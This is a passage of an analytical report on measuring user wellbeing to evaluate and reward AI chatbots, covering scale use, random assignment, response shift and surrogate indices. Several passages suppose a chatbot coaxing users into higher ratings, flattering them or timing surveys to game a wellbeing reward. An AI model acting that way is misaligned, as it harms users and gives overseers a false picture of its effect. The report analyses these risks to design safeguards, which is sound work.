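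*Happiness and voting*, a 2020 study of four decades of European elections, found that national wellbeing explained more of the variation in governing parties' vote share than the usual economic indicators. According to *It's happiness, stupid*, a rise of one standard deviation in a country's wellbeing is associated with a vote share about 8.5 points higher for governing parties.

None of this shows that raising life satisfaction would win votes. Cotofan had 95 observations, but they came from only eight elections, and a recession or a popular leader could affect both wellbeing and votes across the whole country. Only some of her models allow for such national shocks. People may also feel better about their lives because their party is in power. That is a particular problem for her measure of support between elections, because people reported their satisfaction and support in the same survey.

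Evidence on whether satisfied people are more likely to vote is mixed. World Happiness Report (2019) describes research in which people who were "very satisfied" with life had a 6.7-point higher chance of voting than those who were "not very satisfied", a difference close to the effect of education. It also mentions a positive link between happiness and voting in village elections in rural China. But studies that followed the same people over time in Germany and Switzerland found no significant link between life satisfaction and taking part in politics.

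### Whether people choose what would satisfy them most

Economists have also asked whether people choose the option they expect to give them the highest wellbeing score. If they do, the score is a good stand-in for what they want, and a system that raises it would give them what they would have chosen.

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put hypothetical choices to 2,699 Americans, including patients in a doctor's waiting room, students and people from a national sample. One choice was between a job that pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one that pays $140,000 and allows six. People said which job they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life.

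The option people said they would choose matched the one they predicted would give them greater wellbeing 83% of the time, though the rate ranged from well below 50% to above 95% depending on the question and the group. The mismatches were systematic. People also cared about purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status, beyond what these would add to their own wellbeing. They chose the option with more money more often than they predicted it would make them happier. Life satisfaction predicted choices better than happiness did. The match was worst for the kinds of decision that students considered important in their own lives.

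The researchers then studied a real decision. American medical students rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and a matching system uses the rankings to place them in a way that gives them good reason to rank honestly. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2013) surveyed 561 students just after they had submitted their rankings. The students predicted their happiness, life satisfaction and place on the ladder for each of their top four programmes.

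| Question | Preferred programme scored higher | Same, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| Cantril ladder | 65% | 80% |
| Life satisfaction during training | 59% | 77% |
| Happiness during training | 52% | 71% |
| Anxiety during training | 38% | 53% |

The ladder did best, and anxiety did little better than chance. These rates may be too high, because the students had just made their choice and had a motive to justify it.

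The scores were much worse at showing how students traded one feature of a programme against another. Compared with students' real choices, the scores gave too little weight to the programme's prestige and to how much the student's partner liked it, and too much to social life. A score can often pick the right programme and still get the trade-offs wrong. Suppose a student's choices follow 3 × partner's rating + social life, while their predicted satisfaction follows partner's rating + 2 × social life. Both formulas favour a programme that is better on both counts, but one point of the partner's rating is worth three points of social life in the first formula and only half a point in the second.

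| Programme | Partner's rating | Social life | Value in choice | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 28 | 21 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 19 | 18 |

B beats A on both counts, so choice and satisfaction agree. C is worse than A for the partner but better for social life, and the student prefers A but would report more satisfaction at C. Agreement is common when one option is better in most respects. It is less reliable when people have to give up one good thing for another, as they often do in the major decisions an assistant helps with.

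The errors people often make in predicting how they will feel can't explain these mismatches, because the students' choices and predictions rested on the same beliefs. They knowingly ranked some programmes above others that they expected to satisfy them more. They may have wanted things other than their own satisfaction, or they may have given in to family pressure or cared too much about prestige. Benjamin and colleagues don't say which of these motives should count. This matters for AI systems because, if the student in the example had to choose between A and C, a system that maximises predicted satisfaction would recommend C despite the student's concern for their partner.

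Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found in *What Do People Want?* that people most valued concrete things such as their family's wellbeing, financial security and health. Their priorities varied a lot within demographic groups but not between them, so a company couldn't work out a user's priorities from their age or sex.

### If a chatbot raises the score

The quitting figures come from workers whose job ratings nobody was trying to change. Suppose an employer gives 1,000 workers who rate their job 2 out of 7 a chatbot that is rewarded for raising that rating, and a year later they all answer 6. If the British figures still applied, about 100 of them would quit over the next year instead of about 250.

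Whether resignations fall depends on how the chatbot raised the rating. If it helped people get better shifts and settle disputes with their managers, far fewer should quit. If it only coaxed them into giving a higher number, about 250 will still leave, because the link between the rating and quitting breaks once the rating is a target. The employer could detect this by comparing their resignations with those of similar workers who didn't get the chatbot.

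Checking whether wellbeing ratings predict later behaviour would not reveal the harm if a chatbot persuaded people to put up with a bad job. Their ratings would rise and fewer of them would quit, so the ratings would still predict behaviour as well as before, even though some of those workers would have been better off leaving.

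## Which uses of the scores survive these problems

An employer that gave the job chatbot to a random half of its workers could find out whether the chatbot had raised their ratings, but not whether it had improved their jobs. The reporting function, R = a + bW, helps to distinguish the problems with wellbeing scores that random assignment removes from those it leaves.

### What random assignment removes

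Suppose a company randomly gives each user either the old or the new version of a chatbot. With the old version, a user answers a + bW. If the new version changes their wellbeing by t, they answer a + b(W + t). The difference is:

(a + b(W + t)) − (a + bW) = bt

The shift, a, cancels out. Nobody can use both versions at once, but random assignment gives the two groups roughly the same mix of people, so the difference between their average scores estimates the average of bt.

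For example, suppose everyone has a wellbeing of 5, but half of them add 2 points to every answer. If users are randomly assigned, the old version's group averages 6. If the new version raises everyone's wellbeing by 0.2, its group averages 6.2, and the gap matches the real effect. Now suppose users choose their own version, and the people who add 2 points make up 60% of the new version's users and 40% of the old one's. The averages are then 6.4 and 5.8, a gap three times the real effect. Under random assignment, the share of people who add 2 points will still differ a little between the groups by chance, but the confidence interval allows for that.

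Differences in stretch don't cancel, because b is still in the result. People who use more of the scale count for more, and this can even reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose half the users have a stretch of 1.4 and gain 0.3 points of wellbeing from the new version, while the other half have a stretch of 0.6 and lose 0.5. The true average change is −0.1, but the average change in answers is:

(1.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5) ÷ 2 = +0.06

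In *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, Goff (2022) proves a more general result that doesn't require straight-line reporting functions. It requires only that nobody gives a lower answer when their wellbeing rises, and that the treatment doesn't change how people report. The gap between the averages is then a weighted sum of the effects on individuals, with no negative weights. The gap can't have the wrong sign if a version helps some people and harms nobody, but it can if the version also harms some. Many changes to a chatbot probably do both, since a version that challenges people more will suit some of them and upset others.

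Goff also examines whether researchers can compare the sizes of effects. In his simulations, unequal weighting distorted these comparisons badly only when the effects were implausibly large, which is reassuring for a company comparing two small software changes. Comparing the effect of a chatbot with the effect of income is riskier. Even with linear reporting functions, the effect of an either-or change, such as getting the chatbot, can look up to twice as large as it should relative to the effect of a continuous variable, such as income. The Treasury's upper value for a WELLBY is based on income, so using it could overstate the monetary value of a chatbot's benefits.

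### When the system changes how people answer

Random assignment doesn't help if the new version itself changes the reporting function. If it moves a user's shift from a to a′ and their stretch from b to b′, the difference in their answers becomes:

(a′ − a) + (b′ − b)W + b′t

Only the last term depends on the change in wellbeing. The table shows what happens to a user with a wellbeing of 7 who answers 7 with the old version (a = 0, b = 1).

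| Effect of the new version | New answer | Apparent change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the shift by 0.3 | 7.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Raises wellbeing by 0.5 and cuts the stretch to 0.9 | 6.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Lowers wellbeing by 0.2 and raises the shift by 0.3 | 7.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

Health researchers call this kind of change response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards, participants rated themselves more dogmatic but said in interviews that the course had helped. Howard and colleagues suggested that the participants now judged themselves by a different standard.

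The distortion may be small in practice. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* (Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed four trials of treatments for insomnia, for depression in people with diabetes, and for cancer survivors who wanted psychological support. It found signs of response shift in every treated group and in some control groups, but correcting for it barely changed the results. But those treatments had medium to large effects. A distortion of 0.05 SD would hardly matter next to an effect of 0.5 SD, but it would be twice the gain from the debt-advice chatbot.

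The direction of the distortion is also hard to predict, so a company can't subtract a standard correction. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial with 155 patients in which response shift made the improvement look smaller than it was. Psychotherapy patients in the trial changed their standards more than patients on medication. Verdam and colleagues cite a study of students treated by school counsellors in which response shift made the treatment look better than it was.

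### Five uses of the scores

Ranking groups or countries by their average score is open to most of these problems. Differences in shift don't cancel, and the groups may answer in different modes or languages. A very wide gap, such as the one between the happiest and unhappiest countries, probably reflects a real difference, but a gap of 0.1 points between two groups of users may not.

Tracking one population over time removes fixed differences in shift, provided the same kinds of people keep answering. Suppose an app expands into a country where people have the same wellbeing but rate it one point lower, and the newcomers make up a fifth of its users. The average falls by 0.2 though nobody's wellbeing has changed. Rescaling happens more slowly, so a series of scores shows a sudden drop, such as Britain's in the pandemic, more reliably than a change across generations.

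Randomly assigning people to two versions mostly cancels the effects of mode and season along with the shift. It does not remove stretch, response shift or any difference between the groups in who drops out. The main practical obstacle is that detecting a gain of 0.05 points requires 25,000 people per group.

If the score is a reward, differences in stretch affect every decision the system makes. Suppose it can raise either an expressive user's wellbeing by 1 point or a reserved user's by 2. With stretches of 1.4 and 0.6, their answers would rise by 1.4 and 1.2, so the system would help the expressive user. The system may also game the score by influencing when people answer, who stays and what they expect from life.

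Using the scores to set a floor is much more modest. Suppose 10% of an app's users normally answer 4 or less on life satisfaction, and the company surveys a random 5,000 of them each month. It promises to investigate whenever the share passes 11%. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every nine years. If a bad update raised the true share to 12%, the rule would detect it in the first month about 98% of the time. If the share rose only to 10.5%, the rule would detect it in about one month in eight. A floor can therefore detect large harms but often misses small ones. A false alarm takes some staff time and doesn't change the product.

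| Use | Differences in shift and stretch | Changes in the reporting function | Mode, timing and who answers | Small effects | Gaming | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking groups or countries | Serious | Minor if surveyed together | Serious if methods differ | Minor in large samples | Moderate if money follows the ranking | Wide gaps only |
| Tracking one population | Mostly cancel | Serious over many years | Serious if methods or members change | Minor in large samples | Low while nothing depends on the score | Sudden, large changes |
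| Comparing versions at random | Shift cancels, stretch remains | Serious if one version causes them | Mostly cancel, except dropout | Serious | Moderate if the company picks the best of many versions | Large trials of a few versions |
| Rewarding a system | Stretch skews who gets help | Serious, and the reward encourages them | Serious if the system controls them | Severe | Severe | Little, without strong safeguards |
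| Setting a floor for review | Affect who falls below the line | Can hide a slow decline | Can cause false alarms | Small harms go unnoticed | Moderate if managers lose out from reviews | Detecting large harms |

### Predicting long-run wellbeing from early signals

Life satisfaction answers arrive too late and too rarely to train a system that changes every day. A surrogate index may get around this. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine several early signals into one prediction of a later outcome. The method needs one dataset that contains both the early signals and the later outcome, and an experiment that has recorded only the early signals so far.

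Suppose a company knows its past users' mood at two weeks, whether they had acted on a plan they made with the chatbot, and their life satisfaction a year later. From these it estimates:

predicted life satisfaction = 5 + 0.2 × mood + 0.4 × acted (1 if yes, 0 if no)

It then tests a new version for two weeks. The new version raises mood by 0.5 points and the share of people who acted from 30% to 40%. The predicted gain after a year is:

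0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14 points

The company could also reward the system for raising the prediction. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a test in which a policy that maximised a surrogate index for 18-month revenue beat the existing policy. A policy that maximised revenue in the first months showed no detectable improvement over the existing one.

The index also reduces noise. If the early signals explain a tenth of the variation in later life satisfaction, and the method's assumptions hold, a trial needs only about a tenth as many people. For the debt-advice chatbot, that would be 2,500 per group instead of 25,000. But an index's confidence intervals can be too narrow because they leave out the risk that the assumptions are false. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a report on a workshop where 26 experts from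 online platforms and universities discussed how to predict long-run effects.

Besides random assignment, or something equivalent, the method needs two assumptions:

- **Surrogacy.** Once we know a user's early signals, knowing which version they had tells us nothing more about their later outcome. The version's whole effect must pass through the signals.
- **Comparability.** The signals must predict the outcome in the experiment just as they did in the earlier data.

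Athey and colleagues show that nobody can test these assumptions without long-run results from the experiment itself. They had such results for a Californian job-training programme, which raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average over nine years. They built the index from data on three other places in the state and compared its predictions with that figure:

| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far | Index's prediction for nine years |
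|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |

After six quarters, the index's estimate was close to the long-run effect, while the effect measured up to then was almost twice as large. But the early signals were employment, earnings and benefit payments, which are much closer to the long-run outcome than a user's mood after two weeks is to how they will judge their life in a year. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) checked the method against nine long-run trials in development economics and found that its estimates tended to be too low.

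A chatbot that pleases people at first could make the index err in the other direction. Suppose a flattering version raises mood at two weeks by a full point, so the index predicts a gain of 0.2. In the earlier data, mood rose mostly because the chatbot had helped with a problem. A better mood from flattery may not last, in which case comparability fails. Surrogacy also fails if the flattered users spend less time with friends and this lowers their life satisfaction by 0.3 points without affecting either early signal. The company would then release a version that makes people worse off. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising, where clicks predict purchases until someone introduces clickbait.

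Cheerful people are also likely to report both a better mood and a better life, so the 0.2 may be too large even for an honest chatbot. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how hidden traits like cheerfulness can lead a company to choose changes that raise short-term engagement but reduce long-term retention.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants at first found the warmer chatbots more engaging, but most of that lead disappeared within a month because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. An index built on first impressions would have overstated the lasting appeal of warmth.

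For ordinary product changes, short-run results often predict long-run results well. In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, predictions from 14 days of Netflix data led to the same statistical conclusions as 63-day results about 95% of the time, but missed at least a fifth of the changes that the longer results would have favoured. Sigerson and colleagues report that effects rarely change sign over time, but list changes to content quality among the exceptions. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattery seems closer to clickbait than to an ordinary product change, so the exceptions may be the better guide for chatbots. All of this evidence concerns engagement or revenue, so it doesn't show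 that early signals predict wellbeing.

### Safeguards and their costs

Benjamin and colleagues recommend measuring scale use in randomised experiments, and a company could do this with calibration questions. It would need at least two to estimate both shift and stretch. Their study used 18, which at ten seconds each would add three minutes to a survey that might otherwise take one minute, and some people will not finish it.

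Keeping to one survey mode takes little work at first. The company uses the same web form, wording and question order every time, on randomly chosen days. When it wants to improve the survey, it must run the old and new forms side by side for a while to measure the difference. A single mode also excludes some people, such as those who can't easily read a web form.

The company could ask a university or a statistics agency to run the survey. That would prevent the chatbot from choosing when users are surveyed or coaxing them just before they answer, and managers couldn't discard unfavourable results. The outside body would need users' contact details and a record of which version each person had, which creates a privacy risk. Its survey would probably also get fewer replies than a question inside the app. At £5 for each completed survey, 50,000 responses would cost £250,000. An independent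 survey still can't stop a chatbot from lowering people's expectations over months of conversation.

The most direct way to check a surrogate index is to keep some users on the old version for months. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute" for a well-run long-term experiment. They say that even a few such experiments can show whether an index works, but that building an index from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as signals. Most tests on online platforms last three days to three months, though at least seven platforms have run some for longer. Long tests are expensive to maintain, and the product usually changes during them, so the result may apply to a version that no longer exists. Users kept on the old version may also switch to a competitor's chatbot.

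The group held back also misses any benefit. If the debt-advice chatbot works as well as the example assumed, keeping 25,000 people from it for six months loses 625 WELLBYs. At the Treasury's value per WELLBY, that loss is worth about £8 million, as much as the chatbot costs. If the chatbot turns out to be harmful, the delay protects those people from it.

Reporting several measures side by side makes it harder for one faulty score to decide the outcome. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) proposes a "Human Impact Scorecard" for AI applications, based on Sen's idea of capabilities as developed with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. An organisation picks the capabilities that matter where it will use the system, such as bodily health in a hospital, and then chooses measures for each. The scorecard can include written assessments as well as numbers.

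A scorecard for the warmer chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial would have shown better mood after chats, no change in emotional health and more sadness when the conversations ended. A manager who saw only the mood figure would probably have approved the chatbots. With all three figures, someone has to decide how much each one matters, and managers may disagree. If the company settles this with a weighted sum of the measures, it has a single score again, and a system could be trained to raise it.
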